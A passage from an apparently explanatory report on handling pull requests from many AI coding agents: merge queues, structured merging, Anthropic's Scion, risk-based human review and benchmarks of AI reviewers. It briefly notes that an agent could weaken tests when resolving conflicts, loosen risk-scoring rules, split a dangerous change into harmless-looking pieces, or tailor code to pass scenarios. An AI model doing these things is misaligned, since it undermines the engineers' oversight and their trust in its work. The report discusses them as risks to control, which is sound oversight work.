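Five is the best batch size here and eight is nearly as good, and either would be enough for the shop. Larger batches fail so often that retesting uses up the test runs that batching saves. Splitting a failed batch in half, and then splitting whichever half fails, usually takes fewer runs than testing every change separately.

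How much batching helps depends heavily on the failure rate. If 20% of changes fail, a batch of eight passes only 17% of the time, and the queue handles 75 changes a day, hardly more than without batches. It therefore helps to require each change to pass the tests on its agent's own branch before it joins the queue. Tests that fail at random also cause more trouble with batches, since one false alarm can send eight good changes back for retesting.

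Real failures aren't independent. If several agents make the same mistake because they run on the same model, the failures fall in fewer batches, and more batches pass than the formula predicts. Fewer pass than predicted when changes work alone but conflict with each other.

A passing batch is also weaker evidence that each change works on its own. The tests passed with all eight changes in place, so one change may have hidden a fault in another, and that fault can appear if the team later undoes only the change that hid it.

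Teams with large codebases can also split the queue. Smol AI proposes a repository that links every change to the parts of the product it affects and the evidence it needs before release. A new banner on the home page then wouldn't have to wait behind a change to payments. The safety of this approach depends on how accurately the repository maps what affects what, because a missing link between two parts would let a semantic conflict through.

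### Merging by structure

Some textual conflicts exist only because Git works line by line. If two agents each add an unrelated function at the end of the same file, Git reports a conflict because both inserted text in the same place.

A structured merge tool first parses each version into a syntax tree, which represents the program as nested parts, such as statements inside functions inside a file. It then matches the parts across the three versions and merges the trees. In the example, it finds two new functions with different names and keeps both. Semi-structured tools do this only for larger parts, such as whole functions, and merge the text inside them line by line. This is simpler and makes it easier to support more languages.

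This should help with some of the conflicts that Xu and colleagues found, since most were in source code. Some of the files that two agents created under the same name might also contain compatible functions. But a merge tool can't use syntax to determine whether a file should exist, so the quarter of conflicts in which one side deleted a file that the other edited would still need a decision.

Tools that remove pointless textual conflicts save time, but they can also weaken oversight. Even a pointless conflict makes someone look at two changes together, which may be the only chance to notice that two new functions do the same job.

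### Looking for semantic conflicts

A team can search for semantic conflicts without waiting for its ordinary tests to find them. Subramanian and colleagues cite earlier research that does this with static analysis, and work on formally verified merging, which tries to prove that a merged program keeps the behaviour changes each side intended.

Static analysis traces how values move through the merged program to find places where code one agent changed affects code the other changed. In the invoice example, agent 17 changed the order of the list, and agent 22's new line takes the first item from that list, so the tool would flag the pair. It would also flag the pair if agent 17 had only made the function faster. The tool can detect the connection but not whether it is harmful, so someone has to sort the real conflicts from the false alarms.

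Generated tests produce more concrete evidence. A program writes many small tests and runs them on the ancestor, on each agent's branch and on the merged version. One test might create a customer with a March invoice and a May invoice and check that the page shows May as the latest. The test passes on agent 22's branch and fails on the merged version, so the merge has lost something that agent 22 added. An engineer can rerun the test and see the wrong invoice. But the method finds only the conflicts that its tests trigger, and a generator that never creates a customer with two invoices would miss this one.

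Subramanian and colleagues suggest checking a merge in order: the text merges, the program builds, the tests pass, and the program meets a written specification. Passing one check should never count as evidence of passing the next. They haven't tested the later checks, but the principle is a useful reminder that "no conflicts" on a pull request page doesn't mean "safe to merge".

### Letting a model resolve the conflict

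With forty agents, a model could also resolve textual conflicts, as Carlini's sixteen agents did throughout their compiler project. Unlike a line-based tool, a model can read both changes and write new code that serves both purposes.

A model can easily remove a merge conflict but resolve it wrongly. Suppose agent 17 cut the timeout to 10 seconds because customers were giving up on slow pages, and agent 22 raised it to 60 because one bank takes 45 seconds to confirm a payment. If the model picks 60, the merged code passes the tests but silently undoes agent 17's work. The right solution is probably two settings, one for pages and one for payments, which the model can't produce by choosing one agent's version over the other's.

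Subramanian and colleagues measured how far simple rules would get. They took 162 conflicts between pull requests that had both eventually merged, and compared each rule's output with the code that the project finally kept. The comparison covered 1,469 conflicting sections:

| Rule | Sections that match the final code |
|---|---|
| Keep the later pull request's version | 49.6% |
| Keep the earlier pull request's version | 28.4% |
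| Keep both versions | 12.8% |
| Use whichever of these rules fits, knowing the answer | 76.2% |

Always keeping the later version matches the project's own answer about half the time and requires no understanding of the code, so a model that scored 50% on this test would have shown very little. The remaining 23.8% of sections needed something other than keeping one version or both. Subramanian and colleagues have not completed a language model run on this benchmark, so it provides a minimum score for models to beat, not an estimate of how well they perform.

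A high score would not prove that a model merges changes correctly, because the benchmark treats the code the project kept as correct. If the developers mistakenly lost what one of the changes was meant to do, a model that repeats their mistake gets full marks.

Mediratta and colleagues often found in their two-programmer study that a conflict had no good line-by-line resolution. When that happens, someone has to rewrite at least one of the conflicting changes.

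If a team lets a model resolve conflicts, the model should get both original requests as well as the two versions of the code. A good attribution record can supply the requests. The team should run the tests from both branches on the result and block any resolution that deletes or weakens a test. It should also save the resolution as a separate commit, so a reviewer can read the few lines the model decided on, which would otherwise be hard to find in a large merge. When the requests contradict each other, such as when two engineers want different timeouts for the same page, the people who made them should decide.

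### Why Anthropic replaced Git

Anthropic began merging more changes than its version of this machinery could handle. In May 2026, the company merged about 2,500 changes a day into its monorepo, the single repository that holds nearly all its code. Willison reproduces a chart in which the daily number passes 10,000 by mid-August and peaks on 9 September at 30,401, or about one merge every three seconds.

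At that pace, even the last step of a merge is difficult. If two people send changes to the same Git branch at once, Git accepts the first and rejects the second. The second sender then has to fetch the new version, combine it with their change and try again. If this takes ten seconds, three or four other changes arrive in the meantime and Git rejects the second attempt too. Facebook had the same problem years earlier. In *An outsider’s perspective on Scion and Mononoke*, typesanitizer recalls a 2017 talk on Facebook's solution, in which the server moved each incoming change onto the newest version so that senders no longer had to race each other.

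Copying the code was the larger burden. Anthropic's tests alone checked out the code about 25 million times a day, or several hundred times for each merged change even at the September peak. The main branch's history was almost 100 GB. *Anthropic's Scion* (Newman, 2026) reports that the company at one point ran several hundred internal copies of the Git server to spread the load, and that these became harder to operate as merges increased.

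A team of seven built a replacement called Scion, along with a new code-review tool called Antique, and moved the whole monorepo over in five months. Newman compares this with a similar move at Google, which took more than four years, though Google's task was harder.

In Scion, the server performs most of the operations that Git runs on each user's machine. It records each change as a "changeset", an entry in a central log. The changeset lists the files that differ from the previous version and points to their stored contents, whereas a Git commit points to a snapshot of the whole file tree. Because the server creates the changesets, every machine can use them immediately and download only the files it needs.

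Anthropic reports that Scion needs 200 times less processing power and memory than the Git copies did. Checkouts for tests and research jobs take seconds instead of minutes, and the test system gained 25% more processor capacity. The service that ran test jobs was also under strain. The number of jobs grew 25-fold in six months, according to *Anthropic 7人团队使用Claude以5个月时间重造全新源码系统Scion* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews. The company added capacity to the service, split it up and tried restarting it every day. Eventually, one engineer spent three weeks rebuilding it.

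In exchange, Anthropic gave up the ability to work offline. A full Git clone contains the complete history, so its owner can search it, compare versions and commit without a connection. InfoQ's *How Anthropic Redesigned Source Control for AI-Driven Development* (2026) says Anthropic traded this independence for shared infrastructure and less local data. One of Scion's engineers, quoted by Willison, said that Claude is by far its heaviest user and is always online, so offline use "just wasn't important to do".

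That reasoning is sound for the agents, but relying on a central service has drawbacks for people. If the service fails, nobody can merge, and engineers may be unable to search the history to find out what went wrong. Ordinary clones also provide independent copies of the history, which someone could use to check for tampering. A company with a central system has to make such copies deliberately and store them where its agents can't change them.

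Scion's design is less new than the speed of the project. In *More on Anthropic’s Scion ripping off Mononoke*, sunshowers (2026), writing as a developer of Mononoke, the server behind Meta's version control, accuses Anthropic of copying Mononoke's whole data model without credit. sunshowers cites private confirmation that the copying was deliberate. Anthropic updated its account to credit earlier projects after the criticism spread. typesanitizer, who works on source control at the data company Databricks, agrees that the changesets came from Mononoke. The design's origin is a reason to trust it more, because Meta has run a similar system for years.

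Few companies need to do the same. Databricks was still using Git in 2026 for a monorepo with 20 to 50 GB of history, although typesanitizer had to build safeguards to stop agents from putting repositories into states that made Git extremely slow. At 120 pull requests a day, the online shop will run short of reviewers and test machines long before Git becomes a problem.

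## Choosing which changes a person reads

Even if every merge goes smoothly, the online shop's engineers have time to read only 32 of the day's 120 pull requests. If they read them in the order they arrive, they may spend the morning on help pages while a change to refunds merges unread. Choosing well depends on what human reviewers are good at and which changes could do the most harm.

### What human reading achieves

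Reviewers suggest improvements to working code more often than they find defects. Bacchelli and Bird sorted 570 review comments at Microsoft and found that about 29% suggested improvements, such as making code more readable, while about 14% concerned defects. These counts understate the value of review, because one comment can stop a data leak and programmers take more care when they expect a colleague to read their work. Still, a team that relies on review as its main defence against defects expects more of reviewers than they usually delivered before coding agents.

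Those reviewers also often had easier changes to read. In the Google case study by Sadowski and colleagues, the median change was 24 lines long, and fewer than a quarter of changes had more than one reviewer. At the company with the "2×" mandate, the median pull request had reached 61 lines by April 2026.

The size of a change affects what share of its defects a reviewer finds. In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019) planted defects in one small and two larger changes and gave them to 50 people, mostly professional developers. The participants found a significantly larger share of the defects in the small change. Cortex's *A practical guide to risk-based code review* calls the limit on reviewers a "hard ceiling" and cites the Cisco study, which covered 2,500 reviews and 3.2 million lines. The Cisco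 study only observed everyday reviews, so the smaller experiment is better evidence that size itself affects how much reviewers find.

The order of the files can matter as well. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) found that across 219,476 pull requests, files near the top received more comments than files further down. They then asked 106 people to review a change with two planted defects in different files, and swapped the files' positions for half of them. Position made no difference for one defect. For the other, the odds of finding it were 64% lower when its file came last. If half of the reviewers would find such a defect in the first file, about 26% would find it in the last one. Review tools commonly list files alphabetically, so putting the riskiest file first could help and would take little effort.

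### How people review agents' pull requests

Most agents' pull requests in the large public collections show no sign that a person checked them. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) analysed 33,596 agent pull requests from GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. It found no recorded review for 61.4% and reviews only from AI agents for another 22.7%, which leaves 15.9% with any visible human involvement. A person may have read some of the others, since the study counted a silent approval as no review.

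In projects for which the researchers had both kinds of pull request, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the human ones, so the earlier figures don't show that people neglect agents' work in particular. However, 25.9% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failing check, compared with 1.6% on human ones. The remaining comments included remarks like "thanks" and "looks good to me", so even counting only those would overstate how much checking took place.

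A team that measures oversight by counting human comments will count a reviewer's instruction to an agent, such as a request to fix a check, as evaluation, whether or not the reviewer read the code closely first. The count will also rise as agents need more instructions.

Review seems to have become more common since then. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed projects over time and found that the share of merged agent pull requests without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, the same as for human pull requests. It also cites a study with the opposite trend, in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less as they got used to agents.

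The developer who started the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agents' pull requests, while 21.5% of human pull requests similarly lacked an independent reader. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's work if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. Counting the developer as the author is safer for oversight, because the person who wrote the request to the agent can catch the agent's slips but is likely to miss a mistake in the request itself.

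A single reader was also the norm in research by Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou, reported in Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents*. In 78.9% of 25,264 agent pull requests from mid-2025, one developer both reviewed the code and made any repairs. This was usual even in small teams with more than 30 agent pull requests in three months.

### Why the merge rate is a poor measure of quality

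Raida and Hou found that projects merged 81.2% of the pull requests handled by one person and 80.3% of those handled by several. These similar rates don't show that a second reader adds nothing, because the two groups contained different kinds of changes. New features were the most common in the first group and repairs in the second. The researchers also had no data on what happened after the merge.

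Whether a pull request was merged or rejected doesn't show why. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, tried to find out why by reading 717 agent pull requests in detail. Of the 353 rejected ones, 35.7% had clearly failed, for example because the tests didn't pass or a reviewer reported that the change didn't work. Another 31.2% were rejected for reasons such as duplication or inactivity, and 33.1% were rejected for no visible reason. Of the 364 merged ones, reviewers had asked for revisions or added their own commits in 15.4%, and 79.1% were merged without any visible correction.

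These differences can reverse a comparison between agents. In the wider set of 9,799 pull requests, projects merged 71% of those from OpenAI's Codex but only 54% of those from Devin, another coding agent. Clear failures made up 48% of the Codex rejections that the researchers read and 24% of the Devin rejections. Multiplying these shares by the rejection rates suggests that about 14% of Codex's pull requests failed clearly, compared with about 11% of Devin's. The unexplained rejections could reverse the order again. A company that picks an agent by merge rate may therefore be measuring the habits of the projects that use that agent.

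### What a pull request should bring with it

Before sorting changes by risk, a team can refuse to read those that arrive without the basics. *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, a survey of 239 people by Rahman and colleagues, found strong demand for this. Of the respondents, 78.2% had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Since such pull requests became common, 77.8% said they had more to review, and 90.8% said AI-written work had changed how they expect authors to communicate.

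The survey had each respondent rate eight kinds of change, from documentation to security-sensitive code, once with a human author and once with an AI author. Rahman and colleagues conclude that reviewers put off a change when it lacks an explanation, proper testing or an owner, a gap the researchers call "reviewability debt". Reviewers don't reject a change merely because an AI wrote it, they conclude. These are stated preferences, and respondents may behave differently when forty pull requests are waiting.

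Some of this checking can be automated. *Attempting to reverse engineer code review* (Cate, 2026) describes an attempt to build an automatic gate that a pull request must pass before anyone spends time on it. At the shop, the gate could return any change that lacks a link to the original request, a named owner or a test result for the latest commit. This would save reviewers time, but it can't identify the changes that most need review.

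### Sorting changes by risk

The size of a change is a poor guide to its risk. A 20-line script can delete thousands of accounts, while an 840-line feature may do no harm because customers can't see it yet. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) recommends basing the depth of review on the "blast radius" (what happens if the change breaks), how long the code will be in use, and how many people need to understand it.

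The shop could turn this into five questions, each worth zero, one or two points:

| Question | 0 points | 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| What does the code touch? | Text, layout, internal names | Money, personal data, permissions, the checks themselves |
| How far could a fault spread? | One minor page | Every customer or every later change |
| How easily can the team undo the harm? | By switching the feature off | Not at all, as with leaked data |
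| How well do tests cover it? | Independent tests cover the main cases and the likely misuse | Only the agent's own tests, or none |
| How new is the behaviour? | The program behaves as before | The agent had to make new decisions |

A total of eight or more requires two readers, five to seven requires one, and four or less requires none. Adding points is crude, because four harmless answers can keep the total low even when another answer is disastrous. The shop therefore also lists files, such as those for payments, permissions and the test system, for which a person always reads the changes.

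Neither the agent that wrote a change nor its lead agent should set the risk score, since an agent that misunderstood the change will probably misjudge its risk too. Software can answer some questions from the list of files, and a separate model can judge how new the behaviour is. If the agent adds a commit, the software has to score the change again. The scoring rules also need protection. *We don't require human review on most PRs anymore* describes a company that treats any edit to its sorting script as high-risk, so an agent can't loosen the rules without a person's approval. The company requires a person other than the author to review and approve other high-risk changes.

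### Ten changes and one hour of reading

With 12 hours for 120 pull requests, the shop has an hour for every ten. Suppose ten changes arrive with 1,500 lines between them, which would take 225 minutes to read at 400 lines an hour. The five middle columns give the points for each question in the order above:

| Change | Minutes to read | Touches | Spread | Undo | Tests | New | Total | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
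| Delete accounts unused for five years | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| Let customers download invoices | 12 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| Correct the rounding of refunds | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Add a panel of recommended products | 126 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Shorten a time limit in the test system | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 (protected file) |
| Change the order of search results | 15 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
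| Replace the home page banner | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Rename an internal function | 30 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reword a help page | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Add tests for date formatting | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two people read the account deletion and invoice download changes, which takes 30 minutes of the team's time. The refund and test system changes take another nine minutes. Most of the riskiest changes are short, so careful sorting lets the shop give them more attention than it could before.

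Reviewing the recommendation panel would take more than twice the total time budgeted for review. The engineers send it back and ask the agent to split off the part that reads customers' purchase histories. A person can read that part the next day, and the code that only displays products gets its own score. However, an agent could also divide a dangerous change into pieces that each look harmless, so pieces of one task should keep the task's original tier unless a person lowers it.

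That leaves 21 minutes. The engineers spend some of it on changes that the rules say nobody needs to read.

### Testing the sorting with a random sample

If people read only the changes marked as risky, they will never learn how many faults the low-risk ones contain. So the shop picks one of the five low-risk changes at random and has someone read it as closely as the invoice change. Reading one of these takes 15 minutes on average, which brings the total to 54 minutes and leaves six for overruns.

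The choice should be made after the agent submits its work, so that neither the agent nor the person who asked for the change knows in advance whether someone will read it. The reader also shouldn't know that the change came from the low-risk tier, or they may skim it. They can read it after the merge, because the sorting rules have already classified it as easy to undo.

Over a week, the shop would merge about 300 low-risk changes and read 60 of them. If the readers find no serious faults, the true share of changes with one could still be as high as 4.9% at 95% confidence, or about 15 of the 300. If they still have found none after five weeks and 300 changes read, the limit drops to 1%. These limits assume that readers notice every serious fault. If they notice only half, the limits roughly double.

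A fault in the sample, even a minor one, shows which of the rules' questions got the wrong answer, and the team can then read other changes of the same kind. If serious faults are as common in the low-risk sample as among the high-risk changes, the sorting saves time but doesn't separate risky changes from safer ones.

### Sorting by risk at Meta

Meta sorts changes this way with RADAR, a system that had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them by the time Adams and colleagues described it. A machine-learning model first predicts how likely each change is to cause a production incident. In one example, flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. A flagged change would then be 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, but unflagged changes would still cause 40% of the incidents.

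RADAR therefore also excludes certain code, such as code covered by financial-reporting law, and has a language model read each remaining change. To approve a change, the model must put every part of it in a safe category and rate its confidence at least 8 out of 10. Some purely mechanical changes skip this step because people have approved the method that produces them.

By default, only the safest 5% of changes by people qualify. For AI agents, the limit is usually the safest 20%. It rises to 50% for sets of instructions with a good record, which requires 60 days without an incident. An author whose change qualifies can merge it at once and have a person read it later. Changes that pass a stricter check can skip that later reading.

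Engineers reverted RADAR's changes a third as often as other changes, and RADAR's changes caused incidents a fiftieth as often. This shows that Meta can pick out safe changes, but not that those changes didn't need human review, because RADAR takes only changes that were already unlikely to fail. A fairer test would send a random half of the qualifying changes to human reviewers and compare the results. Meta also raised one limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, but the paper gives revert and incident rates only for all the changes together, so readers can't tell what effect this had.

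### How the Claude Code team reviews changes

The team behind Claude Code has gone further than most in publishing how it decides what people read. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, written with Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, reports that Claude writes about 90% of the product's code. A typical change passes through these layers:

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before the pull request | Claude runs the tests, the build and a linter (a program that flags suspicious code). A second agent then reviews the diff without the first one's conversation. |
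| Required CI | Tests run on several platforms. A failure blocks the merge. |
| AI review | Several agents look for bugs in parallel, others vote on each finding, and the system ranks those that survive by severity. |
| Security review | A separate pass looks for security problems. Open findings from either review block the merge. |
| Risk-based approval | A classifier decides whether the change needs approval from no person, one or two. |
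| Merge queue | The checks run again on the newest main branch with the change added. |
| Release | The feature starts behind a flag, a switch that can turn it off, and Anthropic's staff use it first. It then reaches customers gradually. |
| Recovery | The author and the engineer on call watch for trouble, and then repair the fault, switch the feature off or revert the change. |

Some files always need a person's review. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) lists billing, the program that updates Claude Code on users' machines, and the CI files. An agent's approval never counts as a person's. A company that copies this policy has to enforce it in its code hosting service, and Anthropic's *ai in the pr review loop* recommends a branch rule that requires a code owner's approval. That works only if every code owner is a person whose account no agent can use.

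The team reduced human review in stages. When Anthropic launched its AI reviewer, it wrote in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* that the tool wouldn't approve pull requests because "that's still a human call". In July 2026, according to Willison, the team still reviewed critical changes by hand but increasingly relied on automated review for the "outer layers" of the product. By October, the lowest tier needed no human approval.

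The goal is for most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who may be the author, without more reverts or incidents. The team tracks the median and 95th percentile of human approvals per pull request, the number of human comments, and how long a change waits for a person. It also checks that revert and incident rates don't rise, since a rise would mean people are spending the saved time on repairs.

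Automated review can also waste effort. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes a pull request that went through more than fifty rounds overnight. The reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. The team also turns each past incident into a test for the reviewer and, according to paddo, drops any change to the reviewer that doesn't raise its score. paddo mainly objects that every reviewer in the process is Claude, so they may all miss the same things.

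### What the falling revert rate can establish

Between June and September 2026, the number of merged pull requests in Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. Taken at face value, this is strong evidence that less human reading doesn't have to lead quickly to visible breakage. Similarly, reverts didn't rise at the company with the "2×" mandate as human review decreased.

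The number of reverts may not have fallen, though, and customers are affected by the number of faults rather than the share of changes that contained one. If merges exactly doubled and the reverted share dropped by exactly 40%, engineers would have reverted 20% more changes than before.

The comparison also doesn't show what caused the drop. The models that write the code may have improved over the summer. Agents may also have started splitting their work into smaller pull requests, which would raise the count and lower the reverted share even if the same faults got through. Engineers can deal with some faults by quickly switching a feature off instead of reverting the change, so better switches could reduce reverts without making faults less common. Customers also had less time to find the faults in September's changes than in June's.

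Anthropic sells both the agent and the reviewer, so it benefits if readers credit its process. Osmani's June article reports figures from Faros AI for 22,000 developers. As teams moved from low to high AI use, incidents per pull request rose by 242.7% and merges without any review rose by 31.3%. Faros sells engineering analytics, so it may have reason to publish bad news, and Osmani warns that it has a commercial interest too. Both accounts may be accurate, since the Claude Code team built many layers of checks and most teams in the Faros data probably had fewer.

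Anthropic's account shows that a team can merge far more changes without a surge in reverts when automated checks handle most of the review. It can't show how much the risk tiers contributed to that result, or whether another company would get the same one. The team could learn more by having people read a random sample of changes from the "no person" tier and publishing what they find.

The measures also leave out the knowledge of the code that people gained through review. This system counts human comments as a burden, but at Microsoft and Google they helped spread that knowledge.

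### Should people stop reading code?

Some engineers think even the top tier needs little reading. In *My Robot Army*, Bronsdon (2026) tells programmers to stop reading diffs and check evidence instead. In Bronsdon's process, a person defines the task and its limits, agents write the code and run the tests, and models from a different company review the result. An overseeing model then reruns the checks on the final commit and brings only exceptions and judgement calls to the person.

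The security company StrongDM made it a rule that people on one of its teams neither write nor review code, as Willison described in February 2026. They write scenarios that describe what a user should be able to do, and keep them outside the codebase so that agents can't tailor the program to pass them. A model then judges how often the program's behaviour would satisfy the user. The team also built imitations of outside services such as Slack so that it could run thousands of scenarios without disturbing the real services.

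There is a good case for testing changes with scenarios rather than having a person read them. Running a scenario shows how the program behaves, which a reader can only guess from a diff. Scenarios can also run after every change, whereas reviewers tire after an hour. Research on human review supports this case, since so few review comments concerned defects. Wang and colleagues call "did a human read the code?" an "imprecise proxy" for asking what could go wrong and which check would catch it.

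But a scenario tests only what someone thought to write down. At the shop, the scenario "a customer downloads an invoice" passes even if strangers can download it too. A person reading the diff might notice that the code doesn't check who is asking, although reviewers often miss security faults as well. Bronsdon makes an exception for "truly critical infrastructure", so part of the disagreement is about which code counts as critical. The owner of a refund system may still want someone to read its code, even though a fault there wouldn't endanger lives.

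How much a team can check automatically also depends on where it starts. A team that starts from nothing can design every part for automatic checking, but Cate compares most teams to roads that human drivers share with self-driving cars. The shop has ten years of code with rules that employees know but haven't written down, and it can't write scenarios for rules that nobody has stated. One way to discover these rules is for a person to read a change and ask, "Are we allowed to do that?"

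The other reason to read changes, besides finding faults, is to keep people familiar with the code. According to InfoQ, the Claude Code team believes that nobody has a complete mental model of its codebase. That was probably true of most large programs before AI, when each engineer knew only some parts. The danger is that there may now be parts that nobody knows.

Agarwal and colleagues tried to map this whole dispute. They used language models to sort 3,100 blog posts and forum threads, then built a theory of how the claims fit together. Its central claim is that whether AI makes review better or worse depends on a team's expertise and how the team organises review. The theory describes what practitioners believe, and the researchers present it as something to test.

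No multi-year study has compared teams that read their code with similar teams that don't, so the shop has to decide without that evidence. It can reasonably rely on scenarios for changes where a fault would be visible and easy to undo, and keep reading changes where a fault would be hidden or permanent. Engineers also need separate time to understand the code, because reading scattered risky diffs teaches them little about how a system fits together. Each engineer could spend an hour a week reading one part of the codebase from start to finish and explaining it to a colleague. For six engineers and their listeners, that would take up to a fifth of the week's 60 review hours, which is a lot of time for a benefit that no one has measured. The shop could start with payments and permissions, where it would most need someone who knows the code.

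## Using AI reviewers

An AI reviewer is a model that reads a proposed change and reports faults. It can read all 120 of the shop's daily pull requests several times each. How much oversight this adds depends on which faults it misses and how often it raises false alarms.

### From a diff to a list of comments

The simplest AI reviewer gets the diff and a prompt that asks for bugs. That isn't enough for the invoice feature, because the diff shows the new download page but not how the rest of the shop checks permissions. Newer reviewers therefore work as agents and get a copy of the repository, the pull request's title and description, and the project's standing instructions. In Anthropic's *Code Review*, a team can put these instructions in a file called REVIEW.md, which goes to every reviewing agent. The manual's sample file requires database queries to be limited to the requesting customer's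 data, which is the check that the invoice feature lacks. The manual also suggests skipping branches written by machines, but at the shop that would exclude almost everything from review.

Several agents then search the change at once. In Anthropic's product, each looks for a different kind of fault. *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Copilot gives the whole change to several reviewers that work independently. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) let four reviewing agents read the whole repository but gave editing tools only to a separate agent that made repairs, so a reviewer could not alter the code it was judging.

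The searches produce duplicates and false alarms, so the system has to filter them out. Copilot's cheapest tier does this by voting, posting a finding only if enough of its four reviewers report it. Suppose each reviewer has a 50% chance of noticing a certain fault and a 10% chance of raising a certain false alarm. If their errors are independent and one vote is enough, the system reports the fault 94% of the time and the false alarm 34% of the time. Requiring two votes lowers the chance of reporting the false alarm to 5%, but it also lowers the chance of reporting the fault to 69%.

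The alternative to voting is to have another agent check each finding. In an example from GitHub, a reviewer warned that an app could crash if a product was missing. A file outside the diff showed that the app already handled missing products, which gave the system a reason to drop the warning. Checking can also keep a valid finding that only one reviewer reported, which voting might discard. Finally, the system ranks the remaining findings by severity and posts them beside the relevant lines.

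### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of a reviewer's findings that are correct. Recall is the share of all the faults that it finds.

Suppose the shop tests a reviewer on 100 pull requests that contain 20 known faults. The reviewer posts 30 findings, and 15 of them each identify a different fault. Its precision is 15/30, or 50%, and its recall is 15/20, or 75%. The shop then tells it to report only high-confidence findings. It posts ten findings and nine are correct, so precision rises to 90% and recall falls to 45%. The engineers now waste less time on false alarms, but the reviewer misses 11 faults instead of five.

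Precision is easier to measure than recall in daily work, because people can check each finding. Measuring recall requires a list of all the faults, including those nobody noticed. Benchmarks use faults that people have already found, so a reviewer may get no credit for finding a new one.

### When a finding blocks a merge

Anthropic's reviewer never blocks a merge by itself, because its check always ends with a "neutral" result. To block merges on serious findings, a team has to add a continuous integration step that reads the number of findings at each severity. The Claude Code team has its own way of doing this.

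That step also has to confirm that the review took place. If the reviewer crashes or runs out of time, the result is still neutral and the system doesn't try again. If the company reaches its monthly spending limit, the system skips the review and leaves a comment. A gate that only checks for serious findings would then let every change through.

Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, advise against using AI reviewers as gates because the best ones they tested found only about a third of known defects. Low recall is a good reason not to treat a clean review as approval, but whether a finding should block a merge depends more on precision. A reviewer that finds a third of the defects and is nearly always right can usefully block the changes it flags, as long as something else looks for the rest. People need a way to overrule the reviewer when it is wrong, but the agent that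 wrote the code shouldn't be able to.

### How many faults AI reviewers find

Many benchmarks compare an AI reviewer's comments with the comments people made on the same change, so an AI reviewer can lose points for reporting a bug that those people missed. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built the CRBugBench benchmark from bugs that people had confirmed and fixed. About half came from review comments that led to a fix before the merge. The rest came from later fixes, which the researchers traced back to the pull requests that introduced the bugs.

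For each of 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source projects, an agent received the repository as it was at the time, without being told that it contained a bug. Three models from different companies then voted on whether any of the agent's top five findings described it. The results, published in October 2026, include:

| Model | Found, of bugs that people caught before the merge | Found, of bugs that people noticed later | Findings per review | Cost per review |
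|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 6.3 | $2.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 2.8 | $1.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 3.1 | $1.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9% | 47.8% | 3.1 | $0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 2.3 | $1.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 23.0% | 2.9 | $0.24 |

Between February and July 2026, the best overall score on CRBugBench rose from 47.7% with Opus 4.6 to 71.9% with Opus 5. Much of the gain came from reviewers listing more findings. The score for the top finding alone rose from about 36% to 42%. CRBugBench doesn't count false alarms, so it can't show how many more the longer lists contained.

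The six largest models opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs and reported something about it in 80.2%, but identified the actual bug in only 56.2%. They did worse on large changes, on changes that were themselves bug fixes, and on bugs that weren't visible in the diff.

Performance fell by up to 25.5% on 800 further tasks from two private repositories at a large company. There, 22.8% of the bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects, but this difference explained only a fifth of the drop in performance. The online shop's results will probably be closer to the private ones, because its code depends on ten years of unwritten rules.

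The scores in CR-Bench-v2, from November 2026, look much worse. Its 174 verified tasks come from 11 open-source Python projects. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini found 33.0% and 33.7% of the known defects when they criticised and revised their own reviews. But GPT-5-mini also found 33.4% of the later-noticed bugs in CRBugBench, so the scores are probably lower more because the models are older than because the test is harder. The commercial tool Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1% of the defects even though 78.0% of its comments were useful, so a team that judged it by the quality of its comments would not know how many defects it missed.

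GitHub's own benchmark, which Zhou and Carderera de Diego (2026), in *ReviewBench*, introduced in October, uses 219 pull requests from open-source projects. With a budget of $3 per review, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2% of critical bugs, and the best setup with one model caught 61.3%. Pogorelec reported these scores in December, along with GitHub's estimates for Copilot's three tiers:

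| Tier | Reviewers | Filter | Issues caught | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | 4 | Voting | 57% | About 4 minutes | $0.19 |
| Balanced | 3 | A further reviewer checks findings | 61% | About 4 minutes | $1.18 |
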